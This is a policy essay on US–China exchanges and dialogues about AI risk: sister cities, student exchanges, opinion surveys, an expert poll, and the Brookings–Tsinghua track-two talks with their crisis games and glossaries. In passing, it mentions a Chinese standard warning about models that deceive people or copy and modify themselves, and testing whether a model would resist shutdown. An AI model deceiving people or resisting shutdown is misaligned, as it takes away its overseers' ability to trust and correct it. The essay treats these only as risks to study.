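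Most of the published detail comes from Chinese media. The World Journal names Sister Cities International as the organiser of the San Francisco meeting, and Carol Robertson Lopez, the organisation's chair emeritus, attended. However, in November 2026 Sister Cities International's *Events* page listed past summits with Japan, Africa and the Americas, but none with China. The organisation co-sponsored the previous American-hosted meeting, in Tacoma in 2024, according to the state media report *U.S.-China sister cities summit held in U.S. state of Washington* (Xinhua, 2024).

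In one agreement from San Francisco, Cupertino signed a letter of intent with Xuhui, a Shanghai district where a large site for AI start-ups opened in 2025. The site should house over 600 companies by 2027, according to City News Service's *Shanghai opens new AI innovation town in Xuhui* (2025). Neither Cupertino's page nor the World Journal connects the agreement with AI, although it may look like a link between two AI centres. Cupertino had approved Xuhui only as a friendship city, in December 2025, on the same council agenda as a request from Danzhou, in Hainan. According to USC's *Exchange Database*, a letter of this kind in 2016 allowed Cupertino to begin exchange programmes after its council had approved a friendship.

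The older pairing of Palo Alto, near Stanford University, with Shanghai's Yangpu district suggests how such ties tend to develop. The two signed a "Smart City" business agreement in 2012. For the first three years they concentrated on exchanging students, according to *Yangpu District of Shanghai, China*, an account by the Neighbors Abroad volunteers who run the partnership. Students are easier to exchange than technology, which can require an export licence. Palo Alto and Yangpu became sister cities in 2018, according to Palo Alto Online's *Yangpu District is Palo Alto's newest sister city* (2018).

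### San Francisco and Shanghai

San Francisco and Shanghai are probably the pair of cities most likely to discuss AI risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, Shanghai has a large AI industry, and the two cities have been partners since January 1980. In April 2024, San Francisco's then mayor, London Breed, named AI, electric vehicles and medical technology as fields in which the cities could learn from each other, according to Asia News Network's *San Francisco, Shanghai look to deepen economic ties* (2024).

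Her successor, Daniel Lurie, made Shanghai the first stop of his first foreign trip as mayor and signed a three-year agreement there on 20 April 2026. The two cities describe it differently. *Mayor Lurie Signs MOU Between San Francisco And Shanghai*, from the San Francisco Mayor's Office, lists arts and culture, tourism, sports, education and youth exchange as part of reviving the city's downtown. In the Shanghai government's *Shanghai, San Francisco deepen friendship city ties with new agreement* (2026), Mayor Gong Zheng puts trade, investment and urban governance first. *US Mayor's Shanghai Visit Renews Cooperation*, from the Chinese outlet City News Service, reports that Lurie also hopes for closer work on technological innovation, which his own office does not mention.

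Lurie had good reason to keep to dinosaur exhibitions and ballet, since an American mayor who promised to share AI expertise with Shanghai would invite questions from Congress. Business groups discuss technology more openly. The Bay Area Council's *Shanghai Delegation Celebrates 45 Years of Sister-City Partnership* describes a July 2025 meeting that again focused on sales, covering opportunities for local firms in Shanghai, especially in technology, life sciences and clean energy.

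### Why travellers are hard to study

People who take part in exchanges often praise them. Rob Wagner, the president of Oregon's state senate, spent 15 days in nine Chinese cities around the Hangzhou conference and told Beijing Review that he had come as "a blank slate" and left with very rich impressions. The trip may well have changed his mind, but his account is weak evidence of that because he chose to go, his hosts had an interest in what he saw, and he was speaking to a magazine owned by the Chinese government.

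Self-selection can make an exchange appear to change students' opinions when it doesn't. Suppose that 100 of a college's 1,000 students go to China. Before the trip, 60 of the 100 like the country, compared with 270 of the 900 who stay at home. If the trip changes nobody's opinion, a survey afterwards will still find that 60% of the travellers like China and only 30% of the others do.

In *What Should We Expect of 'Erasmus Generations'?* (2011), Iain Wilson surveyed students before and after they spent time in another European country under the EU's Erasmus scheme, along with students who stayed at home. The Erasmus students were more pro-European, but they already had been before they left, and Wilson found little evidence that their time abroad had strengthened those views.

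For *Exploring the Microfoundations of International Community* (2014), Calvert Jones surveyed more than 500 American students, comparing those who had just returned from a semester abroad with those who were about to leave. Both groups had chosen to go, so the wish to travel could not explain differences between them.

The returning students felt no closer to the people of their host country. If anything, they were less likely to think they shared values with those people, and they were more attached to the United States. Yet they saw the host country as less of a threat. Jones called this combination "enlightened nationalism". It suggests that students can learn how different another country is and conclude that the difference is not threatening.

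This finding bears more directly on AI risk than most of the experiments on prejudice, because Jones asked about threat as well as affection. A future official who came home from Beijing no fonder of China but less convinced that it meant to attack would be somewhat more willing to believe its promises of restraint. However, different people answered before and after studying abroad, so the groups could have differed in ways Jones did not measure. Most Americans who study abroad also go to Europe, where they had little to fear. A semester in Shanghai might reduce an American's sense of threat, or it might increase it by showing her how strong China's technology companies are.

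Lee Crawfurd's *Contact and Commitment to Development* (2021) comes closer to a randomized experiment because it studies young Mormon missionaries, who have almost no say in where the church sends them. It compares people who had been sent to poorer regions with people who had been sent to Europe. Years later, those who had served in poorer regions took more interest in global poverty, but they were no more likely to support government aid.

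Chinese students in America also differ from their peers in China, partly from the time they arrive. *How Discrimination Increases Chinese Overseas Students' Support for Authoritarian Rule* (Fan, Pan, Shao and Xu, 2020) found that Chinese first-year undergraduates at American universities already favoured liberal democracy more than comparable students in China did. Those who were then shown racist comments about Chinese people became more supportive of authoritarian rule, while non-racist criticism of the Chinese government had no such effect. Whether a stay in America makes Chinese students more or less suspicious of the country may depend heavily on how Americans treat them.

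### From students to governments

Governments pay for exchanges partly because they hope a few guests will later hold power. Carol Atkinson tested this idea in *Does Soft Power Matter?* (2010), using cross-country data from 1980 to 2006. Countries that took part in American-hosted student exchanges tended to have better human rights records afterwards. She expected an effect only when visitors had a lot of contact with Americans, came to feel a sense of community with them, and later reached influential positions at home. Antonio Spilimbergo found a similar pattern in *Democracy and Foreign Education* (2009). Countries whose students had studied abroad in democracies tended to become more democratic, while study in undemocratic countries had no such association.

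A government about to relax its controls may also let more students leave, so exchanges could be a sign of reform rather than its cause. Atkinson's data are at the country level, so they cannot show that former students were responsible for any improvement. China fits her argument poorly, because it sent more students to the United States than any other country throughout the 2010s while the party tightened its control over lawyers, the press and the internet.

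The best-known individual case is Alexander Yakovlev, a Soviet official who studied at Columbia University in New York in 1958 and 1959. Nearly 30 years later he became one of Mikhail Gorbachev's closest advisers and a main author of glasnost, the policy of greater openness. His year in New York may have contributed to his support for openness, but he spent much of the time in between writing books hostile to the United States. Another Soviet student in the same small programme, Oleg Kalugin, was a KGB officer, and the Americans who admitted the two men could hardly have told the future reformer from the spy.

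At that pace, a student who enrols today will gain influence in the 2050s. Exchanges could affect AI policy sooner through students who go straight into AI research. According to the think tank MacroPolo, by 2022 people with an undergraduate degree from China made up 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than those with an American one. Many of these Chinese-educated researchers came as graduate students. They can explain each country's research to people in the other, and some still know people in Chinese laboratories, although an employer or a government may discourage them from keeping in touch.

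### How many students still go

Far more students go from China to the United States than the other way. American universities had about 266,000 students from China in the 2024/25 academic year, down from a peak of about 373,000 five years earlier, according to *Open Doors*, the annual count by the Institute of International Education. More than 11,000 Americans studied in China for credit in 2018/19, but the pandemic reduced that number to only 469 by 2022/23. It has since begun to recover.

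Chinese officials prefer to count visitors under Xi's invitation to 50,000 young Americans. Shanghai alone had received nearly 10,000 of them by mid-2026, an embassy official said in China Daily's *Two metropolises seek common ground through city dialogue* (2026). Many of these trips last a week or two and follow a programme their hosts arrange. They resemble Wagner's tour more than the semester Jones studied, and her results do not show what effect a short visit would have.

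Chinese ministries have many staff who have lived in America and can read its newspapers without a translator. The US government will have few young officials who know China as well, because in the 2030s it will be recruiting from the students who did not go there in the early 2020s. False beliefs about China's AI policy are harder to correct if hardly any of the officials discussing it can read the original documents.

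### Trade, motives and local opinion

Supporters of sister cities often point to their economic value. In an essay published by Sister Cities International, Leffel, a scholar of city diplomacy, argues that people have long underestimated the economic benefits of ties with Chinese cities. Culture is another common motive. In a poll reported in the German Marshall Fund's *Cities Need to Talk About China*, 24% of the international affairs directors of European and North American cities gave it as their main reason for such ties.

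The clearest statistical evidence on growth comes from Germany, where Brakman, Garretsen and Oumer (2016), in *Town Twinning and German City Growth*, found that cities with foreign twin towns tended to gain population faster. Thriving cities also have more money for foreign visits and attract more would-be partners, so some of the growth probably preceded the twinning. Any economic benefit from twinning would affect AI risk only indirectly, by giving local firms a reason to want calm between the US and Chinese governments.

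Researchers have done much less work on whether a sister-city tie changes what residents think. Few people attend the receptions, and those who do are already interested. A fair test would survey random samples of residents in cities that signed an agreement and in similar cities that applied but found no partner.

Interviews can at least show whether officials still value the contact. In a study published by the Truman Center (2025), a Washington policy institute, Jaros and Sara Newland of Smith College drew on a year of interviews about Los Angeles, Des Moines, Jacksonville and Hartford. They found that since 2018 many cities with Chinese links had been caught between the two governments. In separate work described by the University of Oxford, the pair compiled American states' actions on China and found that cooperation and confrontation were distinct dimensions, so a governor can promote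 soybean exports to China and restrict Chinese land purchases in the same year.

### What cities could do about AI

Cities buy AI products rather than build frontier models, and criminals use AI against their residents. Some of that experience would be worth comparing between American and Chinese cities.

| Possible work | Status between American and Chinese cities |
|---|---|
| Comparing how cities buy and test AI for public services | Only proposed |
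| Sharing lessons on AI-enabled fraud | Only proposed |
| Sharing lessons on AI-enabled attacks on utilities | Only proposed |
| Hosting expert meetings | Practised on economic relations, only proposed on AI safety |
| Keeping a domestic constituency for contact | Practised |

American local governments already share information about buying AI. San José started the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and its members share standard questions for vendors about how a product works and where it fails. Cities need this information. In 2024 journalists found that New York's official chatbot for small businesses was giving illegal advice, such as telling employers they could take a share of their workers' tips. Chinese cities have also adopted AI quickly. In early 2025 Shenzhen's Futian district began using 70 AI "digital employees" to handle documents and residents' requests. San Francisco, which has friendship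 ties with Shenzhen and has given its own staff an AI assistant, could ask how Futian checks the answers. The two cities could also test their systems with the same questions and publish the error rates.

Such a comparison would cover wrong answers about parking permits, which are far less serious than loss of control. It would still be useful for larger risks because officials would have to agree on what counts as a serious failure and who must report it. The two governments need to settle the same questions before an incident channel can work.

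Fraud is a good subject for these exchanges because both sides are victims and neither has to reveal much to discuss it. In 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million to scammers after a video call in which his colleagues were AI-generated fakes. Police and banks in Shanghai and San Francisco could share warning signs of such a scam without handing over any technology.

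Attacks on utilities are a far more delicate subject. American agencies say that hackers working for the Chinese state have hidden inside the networks of US water and energy companies. A US water manager would be reckless to describe her system's weak points to a Chinese counterpart, who would have the same reason to keep quiet about his. The two might still discuss how long a plant can run by hand after its computers fail, or how to tell the public that the water is safe, but anything beyond that belongs in government talks.

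Hosting is the easiest job for a city, since it needs a room and some goodwill. At a Shanghai-New York forum held at Bloomberg's headquarters on 30 June 2026, Da Wei, the Tsinghua professor who directs CISS, discussed economic relations with the chief economist of Bloomberg Economics. Tang Zhiwen, a minister at the Chinese embassy, suggested there that the two cities take the lead on AI, climate change and green shipping. An organiser could invite two AI safety researchers to the next forum. They could meet privately the day before, since a public forum would be a poor place for frank talk, and the city's invitation might make the visit easier to justify at home.

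Oregon is the most developed example of a constituency for contact with China. Its legislature set up a committee for the state's sister-state ties with China in 2006 and adopted a resolution reaffirming those ties in June 2025. Wagner's delegation to China that autumn included legislators from both parties. People involved in these ties can tell members of Congress that constituents benefit from contact, which is harder for a professor who attends closed meetings in Beijing. But they have organised around students and trade, and few of them will have heard of the dialogues on AI. A senator who supports a school exchange with Fujian may still vote against paying for a meeting of AI scientists.

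## Surveys and document studies of how each side sees AI risk

Dialogue can correct false beliefs, but American and Chinese officials may understand each other fairly well and have incompatible goals. For example, an American official who thinks all Chinese scientists dismiss the danger of losing control of AI is mistaken, and meeting a few of them could correct that belief. But if she thinks China wants to make its own advanced chips so that Washington cannot cut off the supply, she is right, and more talking will not remove the conflict.

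To find a misperception, researchers need to ask people in one country what they think the other side believes, and then ask the other side what it does believe. Suppose American officials guess that 20% of their Chinese counterparts would accept a limit on dangerous AI research if the United States did too, but 60% of the Chinese officials say they would. If the Chinese answers are honest, the Americans have underestimated Chinese support by 40 points, which a dialogue could try to correct. Hardly anyone has studied AI this way. Most surveys and document studies record what people in each country say about AI, or about the other country, without checking whether the other side knows it.

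### Common ground in policy documents

Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, compared more than 40 American and Chinese documents, including government policies and companies' rules for their own AI work. They read the documents in the original languages and sorted the contents using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. They examined risks and preferred ways of governing AI separately, and judged how far the two countries overlapped.

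Siddiqui and colleagues found strong or moderate overlap in several areas. Authors in both countries worried about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems. They also wanted a wide range of groups to have a say in governing AI, and thought AI could improve safety. The researchers then set aside subjects that were too sensitive or too closely linked to existing disputes, and suggested who should discuss the rest.

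| Who should talk | Suggested subjects |
|---|---|
| The two governments | Testing models for dangerous capabilities, keeping them from non-state actors |
| Governments and companies | Technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) |
| Industry groups | Content provenance (ways to show where an image or text came from) |
| Track 2 participants | New approaches to safety and governance |

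The list is a sensible starting point, but it cannot show how much the two countries disagree, because the researchers were looking for agreement and left out the most contentious subjects. Coding documents for the concerns they mention also cannot show what either side would give up to address them. A company that publishes a policy on reliability and then releases a model before finishing its tests would still count as concerned about reliability.

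The overlap also does not prove that either side misperceives the other. That would be true only if some Americans did not know what Chinese policies contain or wrongly thought them insincere, or if some Chinese people made the same mistakes about American policies.

### Statements on extreme risks

In an earlier study, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by officials, scientists and company leaders about the most serious dangers. For the Chinese half, they started with the usual term for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, and then searched for words such as "existential risk" and "alignment".

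Studies found similar fears in both countries. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better versions of themselves, would by default end in catastrophe. China's main committee for cybersecurity standards told companies to be careful with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. In Washington, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a Senate committee that highly autonomous systems could be misused or make catastrophic mistakes. Four senators warned that AI might help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

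The clearest difference was about speech. The Chinese standard that mentions self-copying models also calls for companies to suspend a user who enters "illegal, unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. Wasil and Durgin found nothing comparable among the American statements.

Wasil and Durgin included only people who acknowledged extreme risks, so they were bound to find worried people in both countries. Their study shows that such people exist and that some of them advise governments, but not how common their views are. Wasil and Durgin say that their search was not systematic and could not cover private discussions.

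Parts of it are also out of date. In 2024 China had not announced a national institute for AI safety. A year later Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the new China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of internationally connected Chinese experts had developed partly to join global discussions of frontier AI. A Chinese colleague could quickly correct an American who still believes that China has no such body.

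### "Safety", "security" and "controllable"

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the standard that covers self-copying models and subversive content can treat them as one subject. Americans who agree to a joint project on *anquan* may prepare to discuss accidents while their Chinese counterparts prepare to discuss illegal content.

English has separate words for "safety" and "security", but a single American policy can cover both. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. Tsinghua CISS commented that they put safety firmly within a national security framework. The two documents also promote evaluations of frontier models, which Xiao Qian and other Chinese experts want to discuss. A Chinese reader who saw only the national security framing might conclude that Washington had lost interest in shared risks.

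"Controllable" is probably the most misleading of the three words. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who has researched AI safety at the British institute GovAI, warns that such language can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats. Chinese regulators had used the same phrase in 2014, when they told banks to buy more "secure and controllable" equipment, and American business groups took this as an instruction to buy Chinese.

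American and Chinese delegations could agree that frontier AI must be controllable, then test for different things at home. Both might check whether a model stops when its operators tell it to. The Chinese might also check whether it refuses to criticise the Communist Party, or whether it would keep running if an American supplier withdrew its chips.

Experts can clear up some of this by defining their terms. The Brookings-Tsinghua group has done so in three reports on AI terminology, according to Tsinghua CISS. But governments sometimes choose a vague word because each can read its own policy into it. Even precise wording may not be enough. In 2015 the two governments agreed not to support hacking to steal trade secrets if the intent was to give companies a competitive advantage, but Kimmel points out that neither side trusted the other to judge "intent".

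### Kimmel's poll of thirteen experts

Kimmel also asked experts which subjects official AI talks could handle. He published the results in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington. Seven respondents were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track 2 meetings about it.

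Each person rated twelve topics from 1 to 5, first for feasibility and then for value. Feasibility meant the chance that a dialogue between the governments could make meaningful progress on the topic. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

The former officials gave only two topics better than even odds. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding in 2024. The other was using new AI models to fix security holes in open-source software, the freely shared code that companies and governments everywhere rely on. Kimmel thought a statement of principles might help with the software work, although the work itself would require close cooperation. The Track 2 and AI safety group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable,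 so much of their disagreement was about whether the governments could achieve it.

When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four topics came out ahead:

- the help that current or near-future models could give to someone making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

He thinks the first three did well because specialists can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments generally want the same thing.

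The former officials had reasons for their pessimism. China suspended several dialogues after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States the next year, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel asked about official talks, so the former officials, who had sat in them, probably had the more relevant experience. They may also have been judging AI by failures in unrelated fields. People who give up their time for Track 2 meetings presumably already thought cooperation was possible.

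Thirteen people are too few to settle which group is right. If one of the seven officials had given a topic a 4 instead of a 2, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 points. Kimmel found the officials through his professional contacts, and the others through his contacts and referrals, so both groups may share more of his outlook than a wider sample would. "Better than even" presumably means an average rating above 3 on the five-point scale, which is not a probability.

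Kimmel took some of the topics from Siddiqui and colleagues, who had removed the most sensitive ones. A list that included export controls would probably have produced more pessimistic answers. Since all seven officials had worked for the US government, their ratings reflect what experienced Americans expect of the Chinese government, and those expectations could themselves be misperceptions.

The poll is more useful as evidence of a gap between people who negotiate with China and people who worry about AI. Kimmel concluded that AI safety experts need to adapt their message for policymakers who have become sceptical after years of difficult talks. Participants in some dialogues may find their own government harder to convince than their foreign counterparts.

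### What the two publics think about AI

Recent polls consistently find Chinese people more positive about AI than Americans are. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) reports the views of Generation Z, people now in their teens and twenties, from a survey in 33 countries and territories. Semafor reported on a poll by the communications firm Edelman in November 2025. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* quotes figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index.

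| Survey | What respondents said | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobeScan, Generation Z only | The dangers of AI are "very serious" | 40% | 13% |
| Edelman, in Semafor | They embrace greater use of AI | 17% | 54% |
| AI Index, in Asterisk | AI does more good than harm | Under 45% | Over 85% |

None of these questions were specifically about loss of control or AI-assisted weapons. An American who calls the dangers "very serious" may be thinking of losing her job. The Chinese answers are no easier to interpret. Asterisk argues that optimism and fear can look the same among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. A worker who is afraid of being left behind may rush to use AI and tell a pollster he welcomes it.

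Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, asked more detailed questions of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, which train many of China's future leaders. Four in five thought AI would do more good than harm, and only 17% worried that it could eventually threaten the human race, but 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. Their views on regulation and extinction look closer to those of American adults than one would expect from the headline figures. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities found that 70% of American adults wanted federal regulation, and both groups ranked AI last among likely causes of human extinction.

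The students and American adults differed more over pausing AI development. Of the students, 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, while 43% opposed it. Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of American adults supported a similar pause and 25% opposed it. The comparison is rough because the American poll took place a year earlier and covered adults of all ages.

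On the one question that dealt directly with the other country, about 61% of the students disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 26% agreed. Some of those who disagreed may have thought AI would be unsafe even with cooperation, though that seems unlikely in such an optimistic group. A bigger problem is that disagreeing matched the Chinese government's position. The survey was anonymous, but students had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid, and Corvino and Li acknowledge that some may have given the answer they thought was safe to give.

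### What each public thinks of the other country

*Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports on a commissioned survey of 2,506 adults, which a Chinese survey company conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these adults, 73% saw the United States as a threat to China's national security, but 68% said the two countries had common interests in technological innovation, and 71% said the same of global security. Only 29% saw a common interest in education, which suggests that student exchanges may not be an easy area for cooperation.

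Most of this sense of threat comes from a real dispute. Among those who saw the United States as a threat, 83% pointed to Taiwan. Washington sells arms to Taiwan, which Beijing claims, so an American visitor could explain US policy perfectly and leave a Chinese listener just as worried. The phrase "common interests in innovation" is vague, and one respondent may have had joint safety research in mind while another was thinking of an end to American restrictions on chips.

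In a May 2026 poll of 1,000 Americans by American Compass (2026), a conservative advocacy group, 70% said that the Communist Party controls both China's private companies and its military, so anything that helps one can help the other. The only other option was that the companies are separate from the military. The party does have great power over Chinese companies, so the majority answer is at least partly right. Americans could still learn something more specific from a dialogue, such as whether a Chinese AI company can delay a release over safety concerns without asking an official.

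Opinion on who is ahead in AI is much less settled. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced and 12% thought the United States was, while 18% called them equal and 33% were unsure. According to Futurism, the consultancy Public First found that same month that 51% of Americans thought the United States was leading and only 24% thought China was. Pew let people call the two countries equal, and Public First's reported answers include no such option. Leaving it out could only have raised the share choosing China, so it can't explain why that share was lower in Public First's poll. That part of the difference must come from the wording or from who answered.

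People who feel they are losing may be less willing to accept restraint. In the Pew survey, 43% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI. Yet in February 63% had told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Many people evidently want AI to slow down and the United States to stay ahead. In an earlier survey, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, GovAI asked about a similar trade-off: whether the country should cooperate with China "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". Questions that specify what the country would give up are a better guide to policy than questions about whether people like cooperation.

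### What AI researchers think

Surveys of the public reveal little about the views of the scientists whom governments consult. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers, some of whom knew the Chinese AI world. Those who did reported widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion, and one described Chinese companies as focused on applications and making money. This is second-hand evidence from a few people, but it suggests that the Peking University warning of catastrophe was not typical of the field.

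Several researchers familiar with Germany and Britain described similar doubts, and one contrasted them with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". The American AI companies may therefore be unusual on this question, and a Chinese sceptic would find many people in Europe who agree.

Knowledge may explain part of the difference. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with the main ideas of AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Teaching sceptics those ideas might change their minds. But the worried experts may have read about the subject because they were already worried, in which case teaching sceptics would do little to persuade them.

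### Disagreements that information could change

Technical disagreements, such as whether a model would resist shutdown, are the most promising, because each side can test its own models without trusting the other. Kimmel warns that Beijing may see American proposals for limits as a covert way to contain China's rise. A failure that Chinese engineers found in a Chinese model would probably carry more weight in Beijing than an American warning. The tests might also show that some American fears are exaggerated.

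Simple errors about what the other country is doing are also easy to correct, but the effect on policy is less predictable. An American official who learned that China was further behind than she had thought might feel able to slow down, or might try to widen the lead.

Doubts about whether promises will be kept are harder to remove. The former officials in Kimmel's poll had seen agreements fail and calls go unanswered, so a Chinese professor's assurance would do little to change their minds. The Chinese government would do more by answering a test call on the new incident channel.

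Better information will not settle who should govern Taiwan, whether China may buy the best American chips or what a chatbot may say about the Communist Party. It could even make an agreement less likely. Kimmel believes China is unwilling to negotiate limits while it is behind, as it appears to be with nuclear weapons. If he is right, Americans who understood this would have less reason to expect restraint.

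Some Chinese scholars think much of the rivalry is a matter of belief. Tsinghua CISS has published the argument that talk of an AI "race" deepens mistrust and makes it politically risky to share information. Xiao, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, adds that if each side sees every advance as the other's loss, cooperation on safety becomes hardest when it is most needed. Such talk probably does make the rivalry worse, but the two governments also compete over chips and military power, and would continue to do so without it.

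Organisers could find out how much of the distrust in their own meetings rests on false beliefs about the other side. Before the two delegations met, each participant would answer a few questions, such as whether their government should report a serious AI accident to the other, and then predict how the other delegation would answer. The delegations could spend the first morning on the questions where these predictions were least accurate.

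## Case reports from AI dialogues between policy experts

Only a small share of unofficial dialogues between China and Western countries are about AI. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, counted them in May 2024 for *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024).

| What Concordia AI counted | Number |
|---|---|
| US-China dialogues on any subject | At least 40 |
| Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues focused on AI, held between China and Western countries since 2022 | 8 |
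| Those of the eight that dealt mainly with the safety and governance of frontier AI | 2 |

Concordia AI appears to have counted series rather than meetings, because it treated IDAIS as one dialogue although IDAIS had met twice. Other series have started since. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that CISS held four meetings with European experts in 2024 and 2025. Some people attend more than one series, so the eight dialogues do not involve eight separate groups of experts.

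Most participants were foreign policy and military specialists. Concordia AI found fewer scientists, company representatives and experts in fields such as biosecurity. Groups with this makeup are better equipped to discuss how a crisis might escalate than whether a particular safety test works. Nearly everything known about the meetings comes from participants, who have reasons to think the time was well spent.

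### Brookings and Tsinghua

The best documented dialogue is the one between Brookings and CISS. In July 2019 CISS held a session on AI at the World Peace Forum in Beijing. Afterwards the Americans asked Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, whether the two institutions could hold talks on AI and national security. Xiao Qian told this story at a public event in January 2025, recorded in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States and China?* (2025). The first round took place in October 2019, and there had been 14 by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

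Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said the organisers feared an arms race in military AI, a subject the two governments barely discussed with each other. He and his colleagues chose a two-country format because they thought rules on nuclear weapons had first developed between the superpowers and then spread.

According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the money for the meetings has come from the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, set up by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest. The delegations meet in neutral countries and met online during the pandemic. Private funding protected the meetings from the kind of US government cut that caused Pacific Forum's nuclear dialogue to lapse.

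Colin Kahl, who ran the Pentagon's policy office under President Biden, has led the American delegation in recent years. Its other members include Ryan Hass and David Edelman, both former officials. The Chinese participants are mostly scholars of security and cyberspace. Xiao said she could draw on more than 20 experts in China, who also met among themselves between rounds.

The group published nothing for the first few years. Meserole thought this privacy, along with dinners and side conversations, helped people speak frankly. He also said the delegations were lucky to have met in person before the pandemic.

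Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how it understood a subject. Meserole found the memos on how AI systems fail the most valuable. Advocates of moving fast could argue that the other country did not understand these failures and would deploy unsafe weapons, so caution was too risky for their own country. The memos gave both delegations evidence that the other side did understand the failures, but could not show whether it would deploy unsafe weapons anyway. A Chinese expert may know exactly why a targeting system mistakes a bus for a tank, and the Chinese military may still deploy the system.

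### Simulated crises

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote many of the crisis scenarios the delegations discussed. She began with simple hypotheticals, meant to get people away from their prepared remarks. One of the first involved AI and the use of nuclear weapons, and she was surprised that the group could talk about it. Other scenarios covered disinformation and the accidental use of AI-controlled conventional weapons.

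When the delegations met in person, Schneider could put Americans and Chinese on the same team. They had to work out how a mistake by an AI system might escalate a conventional war that neither side wanted to widen. She made sure nobody could tell from the scenario whose system had failed. The delegations took turns choosing the scenarios, and Schneider learned from their choices which dangers worried each side most.

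Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist, said the games helped him see how a conflict might unfold. He concluded that AI gives commanders better information faster but also creates uncertainty that could lead to escalation. He recalled that almost everyone in the room wanted humans to keep control.

Mixed teams are a sensible choice, given the Indian cricket experiment in which playing alongside men of other castes worked better than playing against them. But hiding the nationality of the failed system removes the hardest part of a real crisis. Each government would want to know at once whose system it was, and one might see an advantage in blaming the other. Since nobody in the game can gain from the accident, the game shows only that both delegations dislike accidents, not what they would do if they were tempted to exploit one.

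### A glossary in two halves

The delegations soon found that they used the same words to mean different things. They decided to write parallel glossaries, so that each side could define terms in its own way and see how the other's definitions differed. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American half, came out on 30 August 2024 with 26 terms. The Americans added nine in March 2025 and one in January 2026. Neither half is official, and the Americans say government policy overrides their definitions.

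"Autonomous weapons" is a good example of why the exercise was worth doing. The American definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It includes weapons that an operator is watching and can override. The Chinese half, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), follows a paper that China submitted to UN talks in 2022 and divides such weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least these five characteristics:

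- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes at any point in its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- It learns and extends its own functions in ways that people did not foresee.

Some drones search an area for radar transmitters and attack any they find, while an operator watches and can call them off. Such a drone is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it is not an "unacceptable" one under the Chinese definition, because the operator can stop it. An American who heard that China wanted to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons might think the ban would cover this drone, when it would cover almost nothing that an army would want to build. The American text does not ban the drone either. It quotes a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over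 the use of force", which leaves commanders wide discretion.

The entries for "meaningful human control" are directly relevant to the understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026. For the Americans, the term means that operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have proper training and a tested weapon. The Chinese experts expect a human to confirm critical steps, such as verifying the target and launching the strike. A commander who approved a three-hour drone operation in advance might meet the American standard but not the Chinese one. But the Chinese experts noted that the phrase was not an official military term in China, so their stricter wording is weak evidence of what the Chinese military would accept.

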